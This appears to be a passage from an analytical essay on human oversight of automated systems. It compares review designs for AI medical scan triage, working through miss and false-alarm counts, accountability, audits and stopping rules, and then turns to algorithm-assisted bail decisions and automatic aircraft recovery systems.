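Design A uses by far the most human effort and misses the most disease. The system flags 920 of the people who are ill and misses 80. A reviewer who finds 30% of the missed cases gains 24, but if she also wrongly dismisses just 5% of the true alarms, she loses 46. Design B raises her gain to 30 but doesn't reduce the wrong dismissals. Design C does best because it keeps the gain of 30 and prevents 32 of the 46 wrong dismissals.

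The first reader's dismissals are right 98.5% of the time, so a hospital could easily overlook the need for a second reader. Whether that accuracy is good enough depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Working alone, the first reader clears about 65 false alarms for each ill person she dismisses, so her dismissals do more good than harm only if a miss is less than 65 times as bad as a false alarm. When she rereads all the negatives in Design A, she adds about 78 false alarms for each ill person she finds. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 78 times as bad, so no single value for the harm of a miss justifies both tasks.

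The same reasoning applies to the other designs. Design C prevents 32 more misses than Design B but adds 495 false alarms. Ignoring the extra reading, Design C is better if a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is more than about 177 times as bad, nobody should be allowed to dismiss a flag. A person would then review only the 5,000 uncertain negatives, leaving 50 misses and 5,049 false alarms.

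The ranking could change with other reviewers. If the second reader approves whatever the first proposes, Design C gives the same results as Design B and wastes 3,016 reads. The software should therefore hide the first reader's opinion from the second. If the first reader is more careful and dismisses only 9 true alarms, a second reader as good as the one in the example would prevent only about 6 misses but would still cause 495 false alarms. Design A would match Design C on missed cases only if the person reviewing everything found 62 of the system's 80 misses, instead of 24.

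The most doubtful assumption is that the reviewer finds 60% of the missed cases among the uncertain negatives, when she found only 30% among all the negatives. She may do better because she has more time for each scan and because one in 100 of these patients is ill, compared with one in almost 1,200 of all those the system cleared. But scans that are hard for the system may be hard for her too. If she still found only 30% of the missed cases, Design B would miss 111 cases, more than Design A, and Design C would miss 79, about as many as the system alone.

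Designs B and C also depend on the system being uncertain about the scans it gets wrong. If only 10 of its 80 misses were among the uncertain negatives and the reviewer found 6 of them, Design B would miss 120 cases and Design C 88. Both would miss more than the system alone, although they would still raise far fewer false alarms. The service should test the reviewers and the uncertainty scores on old scans with known outcomes before choosing a design.

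### Who answers for the 64 missed cases

Design C misses ill people at three points. The system clears 30 with enough confidence that nobody looks at their scans. The first reader overlooks 20 among the uncertain negatives, and two readers agree to dismiss the other 14.

The readers can explain the 34 cases they saw, and they should answer for them if they were careless despite having enough time. They can't answer for the other 30. The service chose to have people review 5,000 uncertain negatives rather than 10,000, so it should explain that choice to those 30 patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides responsibility similarly. Developers define the intended use, document the system's limits and validate updates. Healthcare organisations handle local testing, training, monitoring and incidents, and clinicians interpret the output for each patient.

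The service should write this division down before launch, along with the name of the person a patient can complain to. A reader's signature doesn't settle who is accountable. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of research on AI in nursing, points out that a signature records a checkpoint but doesn't show that the signer had any effective control. The review also found no study that had tested how accountability or redress worked after an AI made a mistake. A hospital could at least test its own complaints procedure with an invented complaint, to see whether anyone can explain the decision and correct it.

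### Finding the misses nobody reviewed

A random audit would have to be very large to find many of the 30 missed cases, because they are scattered among 89,130 negatives that no reader sees. A sample of 1,000 scans would contain 0.34 of them on average and would have a 71% chance of containing none. The service would have to sample nearly 30,000 scans to expect to find 10.

The random audit is still useful for detecting a collapse in the system's performance. If the system began to miss half of the disease it used to find, and made those errors with high confidence, a sample of 1,000 would contain five or six missed cases on average.

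The service should look for ordinary misses where they are more likely, such as among the negatives just outside the 5,000 that people already review. If 10 of the 30 missed cases were among the next 5,000, auditing a sample of 1,000 would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. The service could then decide whether people should review more than 5,000.

It can also follow up patients who become ill after a clear result. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* re-examined the earlier mammograms of women in a Swiss breast screening programme whose cancers appeared between screenings. The radiologists considered about 31% of these cancers potentially missed and saw nothing abnormal in the earlier images of the rest. A later illness is therefore a reason to look at the old scan again, but it does not prove that the system made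 a mistake.

The stopping rule should use a number that is available quickly. Design C finds 936 people with the disease each year, or about 78 a month. If the system started missing half of these cases, the monthly figure would fall to about 40. The service could decide in advance to suspend the system if follow-up tests confirm fewer than 50 cases in a month, which would very rarely happen by chance if the system were working normally. The number of flags would be a poor substitute because most flags are false alarms, so the total would fall by only 8% in the same breakdown.

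Suspension also has to be practical. At two minutes a scan, Design C needs about 39 hours of reading a month, while reading every scan would take 278 hours. A service staffed only for Design C would have to postpone some appointments until it had repaired the system, and it should plan for that before it starts.

### A bail decision

Judges already have time to decide every bail case, so the human limit is how they weigh the facts. The law usually requires a judge to make the decision, so the designer can choose only what the judge sees, when the judge must give reasons and when somebody else reviews the decision. A judge may also know something useful, such as that a defendant needs treatment for addiction, but the bail research described earlier found that only a minority of judges use such facts well.

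Courts often find out that a release was a mistake, but not that a detention was. A court could therefore let a judge override the algorithm on her own when she wants to release a defendant, but have a second judge review the case within a day when she wants to detain someone the algorithm recommends releasing. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, second judges would have reviewed about three cases a day.

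This is the reverse of a rule designed only to prevent crime, and a serious objection to it is that a wrongful release can lead to an irreversible injury. A legislature might make an exception for defendants accused of serious violence. It should also be accountable for the threshold at which the algorithm recommends detention, while each judge should be accountable for her departures from the algorithm's recommendations. If the court assigns cases to judges at random, an auditor can use the method from the bail study to check whether those departures help.

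### An emergency with seconds to act

When an aircraft is four seconds from the ground and the pilot needs five to respond, requiring the pilot to approve an automatic recovery prevents it. Nobody can review the decision before the system acts, so people have to exercise control earlier, when they decide what will trigger the system, what it may do and how the pilot can stop it. They can compare its performance with the pilot's only in simulators, test flights and records of past accidents.

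The system should be able to override the pilot only with actions that do little harm if they prove unnecessary, such as the fighter jet's automatic climb. The pilot may know something the system does not, for example that he is diving on purpose, so a single deliberate action should be enough to stop the recovery. The manufacturer and the operator should answer for the trigger and the limits, not a pilot who had two seconds to react. If he switched the system off beforehand, though, he may have to explain why.

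Afterwards, investigators should examine every activation, and every accident in which the system stayed inactive. The stopping rule cannot depend on a monthly count, because these events are rare and a single failure can kill everyone on board. The second 737 MAX crash came less than five months after the first, so one dangerous activation that nobody can explain should be enough to suspend the system.
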